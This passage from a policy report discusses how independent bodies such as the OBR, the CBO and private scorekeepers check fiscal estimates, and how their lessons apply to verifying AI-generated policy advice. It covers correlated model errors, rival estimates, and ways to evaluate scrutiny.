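Each of these protections makes a bad checker harder to correct. The Labour politician Louise Haigh has described the OBR as an "unelected institution dictating the limits of government ambition". Voters cannot remove its members, and under the rules proposed here ministers could hardly remove them either. The objection would be stronger against a body whose reasons for contesting a popular policy might be too technical for most voters to follow.

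Chote answers that the OBR cannot dictate anything. A Chancellor may reject its forecast, and ministers choose the fiscal rules and how much room to leave against them. John Glen, a former Treasury minister, suggested in the June hearing that rejecting the forecast had become virtually impossible in practice. Glen has a point, because a respected adviser has influence whatever the law says. A checking body therefore still has to answer for the quality of its work, even if it has no veto.

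External review can help protect a checking body from political and commercial pressure. The OBR's non-executive members must appoint an outside reviewer at least every five years, and Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025) dates the third review to February 2025. WiredGov's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* shows that MPs gave little weight to an earlier review by Sir David Ramsden, a Treasury official, because he answered to ministers. The reviewer of an AI checking body should therefore be independent of both the government and the suppliers.

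Hearings let elected members question the checker in public, but they work best when members have something specific to ask about, such as published errors. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026) presents its yearly comparison of forecasts with results as a way of holding the office to account. An earlier, embarrassing comparison found that the OBR had been more accurate than the Treasury used to be over the first three years of a forecast, but less accurate in years four and five. Hughes told MPs that in recent years overspending by departments explained the entire error in the borrowing forecasts for years four and five. The OBR had been obliged to use the government's spending plans, but it now has a legal right to replace them with its own estimate.

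A body that verifies AI policy advice should publish a list of every finding it has withdrawn and every serious error that others find in claims it certified, naming the ministry and the supplier in each case. If the list showed that the body was consistently harsher on one party's policies or more lenient with one company's system, legislators would have a reason to dismiss its head other than disliking a verdict.

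## One official scorekeeper or several

A checking body can correct its mistakes only if somebody finds them, and outsiders who make their own estimates are well placed to do so. In the United States, at least six private and academic scorekeepers estimate the effects of tax and budget proposals alongside the CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation. The outside scorekeepers' figures have no legal force, but legislators and journalists quote them.

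### Who the private scorekeepers are

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, at the University of Pennsylvania, publishes estimates of how federal proposals would affect the budget and the economy. Its *PWBM Funders* lists eight backers: the foundation Arnold Ventures, the National Science Foundation, and six individuals, including the former Microsoft chief Steve Ballmer and the Democratic politician David Trone. The Arnold foundation committed $6.6 million in 2017, partly for forecasts beyond the usual ten years, according to Wharton (2017). Penn Today notes that presidents of both parties have rejected the group's findings, which is mild evidence that it favours neither party.

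The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes, relies on private donations and publishes estimates of revenue and growth. The Tax Policy Center, a joint venture of two think tanks, the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, is best known for estimating how tax changes affect households at different incomes. Arnold Ventures gave Brookings at least $2 million in the second half of 2025, according to Brookings' *BI FY25 2nd half Contributor Update* (2026), though not necessarily for work on tax.

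Three former Biden administration officials founded the Yale Budget Lab in April 2024, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing the math on federal policy*. One of them, Natasha Sarin, the critic of official scoring, is now its president. The lab publishes estimates of tax changes and a tariff tracker whose code and data anyone can inspect, according to the computing centre MGHPCC. The Ford Foundation gave Yale $300,000 for budget estimates and work on redesigning the scoring system. Pinpoint Policy Institute's *Partisan by Design*, a hostile account, adds Arnold Ventures and the California Community Foundation to the funders the lab discloses.

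PolicyEngine publishes open models of taxes and benefits in the United States and Britain. It has a grant of about $300,000 from the National Science Foundation, and it also names Arnold Ventures and Britain's Nuffield Foundation among its supporters.

The newest of the six comes from RAND, a large research organisation. *Breaking Down the Federal Budget* (2026) says RAND staff use AI to break the tax code into separate rules and link each one to tax forms and taxpayers. The staff have published studies of the federal debt and retirement saving. The project's full name includes the von Furstenberg family, presumably its main donor.

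Arnold Ventures therefore funds three of the six scorekeepers directly, as well as one of the parent organizations of a fourth. So six scorekeepers can have fewer than six independent sources of money, though this does not show that Arnold Ventures influences their results.

### Two open models, eleven tax changes

The Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' questions, has recently begun running two open tax models itself. It can then give congressional offices unofficial figures before the Joint Committee's official ones are ready. One model is the Yale Budget Lab's Tax-Simulator. The other is Tax-Calculator, from a collection of open models called the Policy Simulation Library. For Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026), analysts ran 11 invented tax changes through both models with the default settings. Seven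 of the results show the range:

| Change | Tax-Simulator, effect on revenue over ten years | Tax-Calculator, effect on revenue over ten years | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top income tax rate from 37% to 39.6% | +$459bn | +$465bn | 1% |
| Cut every income tax rate by 2 points | −$2,894bn | −$2,927bn | 1% |
| Tax capital gains and dividends like other income | +$2,827bn | +$2,772bn | 2% |
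| Limit the deduction for state and local taxes to $10,000 | +$155bn | +$164bn | 5% |
| Apply Social Security tax to all earnings | +$2,402bn | +$2,862bn | 20% |
| Cut the top capital gains rate from 20% to 18% | −$220bn | −$122bn | 44% |
| Raise the business-income deduction from 20% to 25% | −$199bn | −$67bn | 67% |

Estimating the effect of a higher top rate mainly requires data on how much people earn, which tax records show well. The effect of the business-income deduction is much harder to estimate. Owners of firms that do not pay corporate tax can deduct up to a fifth of their business income, but the deduction's value depends on details of each firm that are missing from the models' tax records. The modellers have to fill in those details statistically, and the two teams did so differently.

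The models give similar estimates of the existing deduction's cost in 2026, $70 billion in Tax-Simulator and $62 billion in Tax-Calculator. Raising the deduction from 20% to 25% would make it a quarter larger, so if every owner could claim the full increase, it would cost about $17.5 billion a year in Tax-Simulator and $15.5 billion in Tax-Calculator. Tax-Simulator's estimate for 2027 is $17.5 billion, but Tax-Calculator's is only $6 billion. One possible reason is that the law also limits the deduction by the wages a firm pays and the property it owns. If many owners in Tax-Calculator's data are already at those limits, a higher percentage would not help them.

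Tax-Simulator shows nearly twice the revenue loss from a capital gains rate cut that Tax-Calculator does, even though it counts the revenue recovered when investors sell more at a lower rate and Tax-Calculator by default does not. The Congressional Research Service found that giving both models the same investor response would widen the gap, so it attributes the gap to the underlying data. The models' estimates of the effect of taxing all gains like other income are within 2% of each other, so their data probably include similar total gains but different amounts for people in the top bracket.

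The Social Security gap comes mostly from one assumption. The models' estimates of extra payroll tax differ by only 3%. But Tax-Simulator assumes that employers pass their share of the tax on to workers, mainly through lower wages, which reduces income tax by $412 billion. Tax-Calculator leaves this out and estimates a reduction of $37 billion. The official estimators make an assumption similar to Tax-Simulator's, so a reader who knows the cause of the gap has good reason to prefer Tax-Simulator's figure as a guide to the official score.

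### When two models agree and may both be wrong

The same comparison includes estimates of what existing tax breaks cost. For the lower rates on capital gains and dividends in 2026, it sets the two models beside three other estimates:

| Estimator | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tax-Simulator | $291bn |
| Tax-Calculator | $290bn |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | $252bn |
| Tax Policy Center | $199bn |
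| US Treasury | $172bn |

The first two figures are both about $290 billion, which is about 15% above the official estimate. Someone who saw only those two would feel sure of the answer, but both models start from the same file of 2015 tax records, which their builders adjust to represent later years. The Joint Committee can use recent confidential returns. If capital gains were unusual in 2015, or have since moved to different kinds of taxpayer, both models could be wrong in the same way.

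The shared file may not be the whole explanation. By 2029 the two models' estimates are only 3% to 4% above the Joint Committee's. The Treasury's and the Tax Policy Center's estimates are below the Joint Committee's in 2026, so the official figure may not be right either.

The two models depart from the official figures in the same direction for four of the six tax breaks in the comparison. This doesn't prove much either, because two independent estimators would differ in the same direction on at least four of six about a third of the time by chance. Their capital gains figures are more suspicious because they are less than 1% apart and both are far from everyone else's.

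### How much an average helps

People often hope that averaging several estimates will cancel out the mistakes. Suppose that *n* estimators have the same typical error σ (the standard deviation), and that the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one estimator's error is no guide to another's, and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the average is:

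σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

The second term shrinks as more estimators join, but the first does not, because it represents the mistakes they share. The typical error of the average is the square root of the whole expression. For estimators who each err by 10%, it works out as follows:

| Number of estimators | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
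| 2 | 7.1% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 5.5% | 7.7% |

Averaging the estimates of five scorekeepers whose errors are independent cuts the typical error from 10% to 4.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts it only to 8.2%, and adding a thousand more scorekeepers would not bring it below 7.7%. Giving one scorekeeper better data could easily reduce the error more.

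Calculating ρ for the six American scorekeepers would require many cases where the true answer later became known, but ρ is probably well above zero because they share data and methods.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

A checking body that uses several AI models would want their errors to be independent, but the evidence so far suggests that choosing models from competing companies may not achieve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

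Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

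Suppose two such models check the mileage figure in the road charge advice, and each would miss an error 8% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 0.64% of the time (0.08²). With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss it 4.8% of the time. The second model would still be worth having because it would catch two-fifths of the errors the first one missed, though an independent model would catch about nine-tenths. The numbers for revenue estimates could differ because the study tested a different kind of task.

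The same applies if the models make their own estimates. If three models each had a typical error of 10%, their average would have a typical error of 5.8% with independent errors and 8.4% with errors correlated at 0.56.

Adding AI judges to a panel helps little if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine gave about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong at once.

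A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority often outvoted it. When models disagree, a checking body should therefore have a person look up the answer instead of taking a vote.

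Models seem to make similar errors in forecasts too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events. Some of that correlation comes from the scoring method, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster records a large error, however independently they worked.

Choosing models of very different ability reduces the overlap in their errors but can lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six advanced ones, the panel went from being equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-company panel, which included none of the weaker models. Varying the method is probably better. A rules engine, an AI model and an economist using traffic statistics should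 be less likely to make the same mistake than three AI models.

### The case for one official number

Legislatures need an official estimate because their rules have to refer to one. If a law bars a bill from adding more than $100 billion to deficits, someone must decide whether the bill complies, and six estimates ranging from $80 billion to $130 billion would not settle that. A single estimate also gives committees a known target when they redraft a bill and makes clear who must answer for a mistake.

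The other argument for one official estimate is that politicians given several will choose the one they like. Suppose five equally good estimators have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10%. The highest of the five estimates will exceed the truth by about 12% on average. If the road charge would really raise £20 billion, a minister who always quoted the highest estimate would announce about £22.3 billion on average, even if every estimate were honest. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the excess would fall to about 7%, because the estimates would lie closer together. More independent errors therefore make the average of the estimates more accurate, but also give ministers a wider range to choose from.

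Having one official estimate does not stop politicians from looking for a more favorable one. In 2025 the Speaker of the House disputed the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the tax bill, saying it ignored the "extraordinary growth" the bill would bring. But because there was only one official estimate, everyone knew which figure the Speaker was disputing.

### The case for several

Rival estimates helped show how unusual the White House's growth figures were. Gale and Pomerleau, in *Don't Expect Much Growth From The One Big, Beautiful Bill*, compare four estimates of how much the House bill would raise output. These were 0.4% over ten years from the Joint Committee, and 0.8% from the Tax Foundation and 0.7% from Penn Wharton after 30 years. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers expected up to 3.5% in the long run.

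An outlier can be right, so Gale and Pomerleau looked into why the council's estimate differed from the others. They found that the council had treated temporary tax breaks for investment as permanent, which accounted for about 20% of the long-run growth it estimated. It had also included a lower tax rate for manufacturers that was not in the bill. Without other estimates to compare, readers would have had less reason to look for such faults.

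All three modest estimates also left out the effects of lower immigration and trade disputes, which would reduce growth. Their agreement was good evidence against the White House's figure but weak evidence that the true figure was near 0.7%.

Several scorekeepers are also harder to capture than one. If a president got a friendly director at the CBO, Yale and Pennsylvania would still publish their own estimates. Private scorekeepers sometimes publish findings that do not suit their usual allies. The Tax Foundation, for example, estimated that President Trump's tariffs would cancel out all the growth from the tax bill. The Pinpoint Policy Institute has called the Yale lab partisan, largely because of where the lab's staff and advisers used to work. A bias towards taxing the rich might show in estimates of revenue from a higher top tax rate, but the lab's model gave a slightly lower figure than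 its rival, though one result is not enough to clear the lab of bias.

Independent scorekeepers can also answer questions that official rules exclude. RAND studied a plan to give workers without an employer's pension a government retirement account with matching contributions. It found that the plan would pay for itself over about 25 years because retirees would need less help from Medicaid. A ten-year score would include the contributions but almost none of that saving. RAND's estimate could be wrong, though, and few people will remember it by the time it can be checked.

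### Publishing the models

Readers learn more from rival estimates when they can find out why the figures differ. The Congressional Research Service discovered the assumption behind the Social Security gap by talking to the Yale team and reading its code. It also published the exact version of each model it had run, so others could repeat the work.

The CBO now publishes more of its own code. *Transparency at CBO* (2026) reports 25 collections of code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. In February 2026, the office released code for ten models, including those it uses for tariffs, building permits and the Social Security trust funds.

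*A Good Start*, from a blog that has long criticised the scorekeepers, welcomes the increase from six collections the previous summer. But it objects that the collections are separate parts, and that an outsider still cannot follow an estimate from the data to the final score. It calls the Joint Committee, which has not followed the CBO's example, a "black box". The blog argues that Congress should pass the CBO Show Your Work Act, which members have introduced regularly since 2017, and extend it to the Joint Committee.

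Full replication would also require the data, much of which is confidential. The Congressional Research Service may not share even the 2015 tax file, so anyone who wants to repeat its comparison must get a copy from the tax authority. Tax-Calculator can run on a public household survey instead, but the results differ. A legislature could let approved researchers rerun official estimates in a secure room, and the scorekeeper could publish an artificial dataset so that everyone else can at least test the code.

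Open code also has a less obvious drawback. If several scorekeepers adopt the same free model, they save money but all inherit its mistakes. AI might have a similar effect if other groups follow RAND in using language models to turn tax law into code, because several supposedly independent models could then contain the same misreading of a vague clause. Public code makes such a mistake easier to find, as long as someone still builds a model separately and compares the results.

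### Workable arrangements

A legislature that wanted a check on AI policy advice could organise it in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One official verdict only | Rules can refer to it | Nobody may notice an error |
| Several verdicts with equal status | Hard to capture | Ministers quote the one they like |
| An average of several verdicts | One number, and less random error | Shared errors remain, and nobody answers for the result |
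| One official verdict, published with its rivals | One number, with disagreements in view | Somebody must decide who counts as a rival |

The last arrangement is the most promising. The official body would still give the verdict that the rules use, but it would have to print qualifying rival estimates beside it and explain any large gap. For the road charge, it might report that its range is £17 billion to £20 billion, that a university team expects £22 billion, and that most of the difference comes from differing estimates of how much people would cut their driving. A minister could still quote the £22 billion, but anyone could look up why the official figure is lower.

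The CBO compares its economic forecasts with those of private forecasters and the Federal Reserve. It says such comparisons are rare for its estimates of what bills will cost, mainly because few other organisations estimate federal costs. A duty to publish rival estimates would achieve little if nobody else produced any.

The duty would also need conditions, because otherwise a company that sells AI advice could pay for five flattering estimates and demand that the body print them all. A rival should have to register in advance, name its funders, publish its code or a full account of its method, and produce estimates for a set of past cases with known answers. It should submit its estimate before it sees the official one, since people who know the expected answer tend to move towards it, making the estimates more correlated. The body should say which rivals use the same data or AI model,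 and count those as closer to one opinion than to several.

Fixed thresholds would keep the workload manageable. If a rival's estimate differed from the official figure by less than 10%, the body would only print it. Above 10%, it would have to identify the main cause of the difference, and above 30% it would rerun its own estimate with the rival's key assumption. Of the seven tax changes in the table above, four would need no explanation, one would need an explanation, and two would need a rerun.

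The United States has six private scorekeepers largely because foundations and rich donors pay for them. A smaller country might have to fund a rival itself. At £100,000 per economist, a team of five would cost £500,000 a year, less than 5% of the budget of the 60-person body described earlier. The money should come through a research council, as the National Science Foundation's grants do, because a team funded by the official body would have a reason to agree with it.

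## Measuring whether scrutiny improves decisions

A checking body can be independent, well staffed and busy without improving decisions. Evaluations should separately measure whether analysis becomes more accurate, whether governments comply better with rules, and whether policies turn out better for the public.

In the road charge example, accuracy improves if the revenue estimate falls from £24 billion to a more realistic £18 billion. Compliance improves if the ministry hands over complete logs and uses the standard assumptions. Neither guarantees a better policy, because ministers may still go ahead with a bad plan after reading the corrected figure. Most research on existing bodies measures accuracy or compliance, since nobody can observe how the country would have done under a different policy.

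### Why cause is hard to show

A government that wants to improve its budgeting may create a fiscal council, hire better forecasters and tighten its spending controls in the same year. If its forecasts then improve, the council may have caused little of the improvement.

Timing also makes councils look good in a simple comparison of forecasts made with and without them. Two-thirds of the 39 councils that existed in 2016 started work after 2007. Few countries had one just before the financial crisis, when forecasts were badly wrong almost everywhere, and many more had one in the calmer years that followed.

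*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) examines the forecasts that 27 EU governments have had to publish since 1999. On a simple average, growth forecasts were about half a percentage point more accurate where a fiscal council existed. That difference disappeared when the researchers compared each country with itself over time and removed anything that affected all countries in the same year.

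EU law required many of these governments to have an independent body. This helps researchers a little, because a government that was required to have one was not necessarily keen on reform. But the EU tightened its budget rules at about the same time, so it is still hard to separate the effect of the bodies from the effect of the rules.

### Evidence on forecasts and fiscal rules

The table gives that study's main estimates, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from its standard errors. The budget balance excludes interest payments.

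| Outcome | Estimated change with a council | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Size of errors in growth forecasts | +0.25 percentage points | −0.60 to +1.10 |
| Size of errors in budget balance forecasts | −1.13% of GDP | −2.31 to +0.04 |
| Optimism in growth forecasts | −0.34 percentage points | −0.90 to +0.22 |
| Optimism in budget balance forecasts | −0.74% of GDP | −1.78 to +0.30 |
| Margin by which governments meet spending and deficit rules | +1.06% of GDP | −0.02 to +2.14 |

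The estimated improvement in budget forecasts is about two-thirds of the typical error, but every range in the table includes zero. Beetsma and colleagues call their evidence tentative. They suggest that councils affect budget forecasts more than growth forecasts because many organisations forecast growth, while the government has little competition in forecasting its own budget.

Councils did not seem to help governments meet limits on total debt, which changes slowly and often for reasons outside a government's control. The study also could not establish whether legal independence or a protected budget made a council more effective, so it offers little guidance on which protections a new body needs most.

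Stricter fiscal rules were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts. A government that has to show that its budget meets a limit has a reason to make optimistic assumptions. A ministry that tells an AI system to find a plan within a fixed limit could likewise get optimistic assumptions without asking for them.

*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), a newer study with a larger sample, uses budget projections from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Countries created their councils in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in countries that had just created one with changes elsewhere over the same period. For example, if the typical error fell from 2.0 to 1.4 points in a country with a new council and from 2.0 to 1.7 in similar countries without one, the council's estimated effect would be the difference between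 the two falls, 0.3 points.

Metz and colleagues find that councils reduced errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending. Growth forecasts improved within two years, while revenue and spending forecasts took four to five. The findings held under other methods and measures of accuracy, so a statistical fluke is less likely. But if governments usually adopt another reform at the same time as a council, that reform could explain some or all of the improvement.

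The two studies have conflicting findings on growth forecasts. The newer one covers more countries, including many outside the EU, and is probably the better guide to whether councils help on average. It also suggests that an evaluation after two years would be too early to detect much of the benefit.

Independence alone does not make forecasts accurate. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) examined deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and found that those of the European Commission and the OECD had some of the same problems as the governments' own. This is probably because outside forecasters lack information, so they rely on what the government tells them and pick up its bias. An earlier version of the paper concluded that governments' forecasting record was no worse than that of the international organisations. National fiscal councils may have better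 access to data than these organisations do. But a body that relied on an AI system's own account of its evidence could pick up the system's errors in the same way.

The quality of a council also seems to matter. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) concludes that having fiscal rules and councils is not enough. Countries with stronger councils, such as those with protected budgets, exceeded their debt limits by less. The difference in overshoot between countries with fairly weak and fairly strong councils was about 1.5% of the country's usual debt. This is a correlation, and governments that respect their debt limits may also be more willing to fund a strong council.

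### Does the OBR save Britain £37 billion a year?

In February 2026 the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, told the Treasury Committee that bodies like the OBR help reduce government borrowing costs. It estimated the saving for Britain at £37 billion to £55 billion a year by taking 1.2% and 1.8% of total government debt, about £3.1 trillion.

The figures of 1.2 to 1.8 points match those in *Fiscal Rules and Government Financing Costs* (Afonso and Jalles, 2019), which covers 34 advanced and 19 emerging economies from 1980 to 2016. They estimate how much fiscal rules reduce the spread, meaning the extra interest a government pays compared with a safer borrower. Britain had fiscal rules for more than a decade before it had the OBR, so the OBR cannot account for the whole effect. Afonso and Jalles also found that independent monitoring of the rules lowers spreads, but the 1.2 to 1.8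 points do not measure that separate effect.

The calculation also applies the lower rate to all existing debt at once. A government benefits from lower rates only when it borrows more or replaces old bonds, so the full saving would take many years to arrive.

The foundation cites two other papers, including the one by Acalin and colleagues, who found that spreads fell by 0.3 to 0.75 percentage points. A fall of that size on British debt would save £9 billion to £23 billion a year. But the estimate comes from Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia, whose rules require specific action when debt passes a threshold. It measures the effect of that requirement, which Britain does not have, rather than the effect of a council.

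The foundation is more careful in its main text, where it attributes the saving to effective fiscal rules that an independent institution monitors. In its summary, it credits institutions like the OBR more directly. The foundation also cites the tax cuts of September 2022, but investors were reacting to the extra borrowing as well as to the missing forecast.

The OBR could still be excellent value. Its budget is £6.4 million, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the average interest rate on government debt by 0.0002 percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 points would eventually save about £3 billion a year. The evidence makes some benefit plausible, but it does not support a figure of £37 billion.

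### How accurate the checkers are

The CBO compares its projections with the results every year. The table, from CBO (2026), covers projections for the fiscal year that begins a few months after the forecast.

| | Average error in past years | Error for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll taxes | 3% | 1% too low |
| Individual income taxes | 8% | 6% too low |
| Corporate income taxes | 18% | 9% too low |
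| Customs duties | 9% | 61% too low |
| All revenue | 6% | 6% too low |
| All spending | 3% | 2% too low |

Customs duties accounted for $119 billion of the $334 billion shortfall in projected revenue, but this error is weak evidence about the CBO's skill. The office has to assume that current policy continues, and the administration began raising tariffs in February 2025, eight months after the June 2024 forecast.

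CBO's comparisons of its projections with actual results do not test its estimates for individual bills. CBO first adjusts each projection by adding the official estimates for laws that Congress passed after the projection was made. If one of those estimates was wrong, the mistake becomes part of the total error and cannot be identified separately. A body that checks AI advice should therefore record a separate forecast for each policy it examines.

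Some of the CBO's projections have been far off. It projected a deficit of $1.0 trillion for 2023, but the actual deficit was twice that. CBO (2023) puts the error at 3.9% of GDP, more than three and a half times the average. In January 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis, the office overestimated revenue for 2009 by 25%.

CBO also found that it had overestimated revenue by an average of 1.2% for the coming budget year and 5.6% for the sixth year of a projection. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in these averages, so the figures measure bias rather than the typical size of an error.

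Critics sometimes exaggerate the CBO's errors by comparing figures that measure different things. *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), by OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns for open government spending, describes a "trillion-dollar miss" on the Affordable Care Act. The CBO estimated in 2010 that expanding insurance would cost $788 billion over 2010-2019, and in 2012 that it would cost $1.76 trillion over 2012-2022. The main provisions began in 2014, so the 2012 estimate covers nine years of full costs and the 2010 estimate only six. The 2012 figure is also a gross cost, while the 2010 figure subtracts penalties and other offsets.

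The same report contains a better test. Subsidies for private insurance cost $694 billion from 2014 to 2024, well below the nearly $1 trillion that the CBO projected in 2014. The Medicaid expansion cost $873 billion, more than the projected $802 billion, partly because of policies adopted during the pandemic. These errors partly cancelled out, so the error in the total was smaller than the error in the subsidy estimate.

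The OBR has had a more persistent problem forecasting productivity, meaning output per hour worked. For years it expected productivity growth to recover from the financial crisis, but the recovery did not come. In November 2025 it cut its assumption for medium-term growth from 1.3% a year to 1.0%. If the lower figure is right, the old assumption would have overstated output by about 1.5% after five years, and would have overstated tax revenue as well.

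Sledge (2026) reports in *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought* that the OBR, in its latest evaluation, found it had underestimated borrowing by around £60 billion across successive forecasts. A large miss does not necessarily mean that the forecaster made a mistake, although the headline calls this one a blunder. The OBR distinguishes ordinary forecast differences from genuine errors, which it would have corrected before publication if it had noticed them. A checking body should make the same distinction when it evaluates itself. An outsider should decide the doubtful cases, because staff will be tempted to classify their own mistakes as bad luck.

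Comparing a checker's accuracy with that of the party it checks also helps. OpenTheBooks quotes the CBO's own finding that its one-year deficit projections from 1992 to 2023 were about as accurate as the administration's. The CBO could still be useful, because the White House may be more careful when it knows that Congress will see a rival figure. If so, the difference in accuracy between the two will shrink as the CBO becomes more effective.

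### What happens to audit recommendations

Audit offices often measure their influence by counting how many of their recommendations governments carry out. The GAO checks the status of each recommendation after four years, and in most recent years agencies had implemented roughly three-quarters of them.

That is a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone, but it measures influence rather than improvement. An agency may adopt a recommendation that turns out to be useless, or write a new procedure that nobody follows. An audit office could also raise its rate by recommending only easy changes.

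If legislators judged a body that checked AI advice by how often ministers accepted its findings, the body would have an incentive to report small faults that ministers don't mind correcting. It should publish the acceptance rate separately for findings that would change a recommendation and for minor corrections.

### What to record from the first day

Some evidence cannot be recovered later. For example, once ministers have read a critical report, nobody can reliably tell what they would have done without it. The body should therefore keep the following records for every recommendation, including those it decides not to examine.

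| Record | When to make it | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| The advice as first submitted | On arrival | Whether advice improves before anyone reviews it |
| The ministers' provisional decision | Before they see any findings | Whether the findings changed the decision |
| Each finding, how confident staff are in it, and the days they spent | When the body reports | Which checks are worth the effort |
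| The final decision and the reasons for it | When ministers announce it | Whether ministers acted on the findings |
| Actual costs, revenue and other results | On dates fixed in advance | Whether the advice or the checker was closer |

Ministers may not want to put a provisional decision in writing. Some might agree to if the note were sealed, the body opened it only for the evaluation, and the law barred earlier publication.

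An outside evaluator should hold the records and publish the results. The OECD principles already call for external evaluation of fiscal institutions, on the grounds that independence requires accountability.

### A comparison group

As with regulatory review, simply comparing recommendations that received a full examination with those that didn't would be misleading, because the body would choose the riskiest ones for full examination. A lottery avoids this problem. The body would fully examine the few recommendations that are too important to leave to chance. It would group the rest by subject and cost, then randomly assign half of each group to a full examination and half to a quick check for serious flaws.

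Two years later, a panel would look for serious faults in the analysis behind each final decision, without knowing which kind of review it had received. The evaluator would also compare how often ministers changed their provisional decisions and how accurate the published estimates were.

Such a trial would be slow. The 60-person body described earlier could complete 20 full examinations a year. Suppose the panel finds serious faults in 40% of the decisions that had a quick check and 20% of those that had a full examination. With 20 decisions in each group, that would be eight faulty decisions against four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the trial would need about 80 decisions in each group, which would take four years even if the body used all its full examinations for the trial.

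The body cannot examine every recommendation in full. Among those of similar importance, choosing by lottery which ones get full scrutiny is at least as fair as taking them in order of arrival, though some people will object to giving a recommendation less scrutiny by chance.

If a ministry learned from its full examinations and improved all its requests to the AI system, the advice in both groups would get better. The lottery would miss this benefit because the difference between the groups would shrink. To measure the benefit, the body could start work in a few randomly chosen ministries and add the others a year or two later. Comparing the ministries would resemble the research on fiscal councils, except that the ministries that went first would be chosen at random.

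### Planted errors and false alarms

The body also needs to know how many faults its staff miss. A separate team could insert known errors into copies of real advice and mix the copies with the ordinary work. In advice on the road charge, it might raise the mileage figure, remove the VAT or delete the option of charging only electric cars. The team would withdraw these copies before any minister saw them.

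If staff found 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of about 66% to 90%. The evaluator should report the rate separately for each kind of error, because staff might catch nearly every wrong number but overlook most of the omitted options. The test should also include real mistakes found in earlier advice to keep it realistic.

A body that flagged everything would find every planted error, so the evaluator has to measure false alarms too. Outside specialists could examine some recommendations thoroughly, select those in which they found no serious fault, and count how many of these the body flags. False alarms delay good policies and give opponents an unfair argument against them.

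Suppose that the body checks 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 contain a serious fault. It flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 80 faulty recommendations and 90 sound ones, and only 47% of the flagged advice is really faulty. In general:

share of flagged advice that is faulty = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the share of all advice that is faulty, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The answer depends heavily on *b*, as the next table shows for the same checker. The last column assumes that ministers drop all flagged advice, and that following a sound recommendation gains £1 million while following a faulty one loses £3 million.

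| Share of all advice that is faulty | Number flagged out of 1,000 | Share of flagged advice that is faulty | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 310 | 77% | £650 million |
| 10% | 170 | 47% | £150 million |
| 2% | 114 | 14% | −£50 million |

With these figures, checking does more good than harm only if more than 4% of the advice is faulty. As AI systems improve, a checker whose accuracy stays the same could start to make decisions worse, because most of its warnings would be wrong.

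The remedy is to treat a flag as a reason for a second check. Suppose a second analyst, who has not seen the first one's reasons, checks the flagged advice with the same detection and false-alarm rates and makes independent mistakes. When 10% of the advice is faulty, both analysts flag 64 faulty recommendations and 9 sound ones, so 88% of the advice they both flag is faulty. The second check raises the gain from checking from £150 million to £183 million, even though the body now misses 36 faults instead of 20. When only 2% is faulty, the second check turns a loss of £50 million into a gain of about £29 million.

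The 60-person body has enough staff for the second look. If each one takes five staff days, like the first, the body could check about 580 recommendations a year instead of 680. It would need to measure both rates again whenever a ministry changed its AI system, since the new one may make different mistakes that are harder to find.
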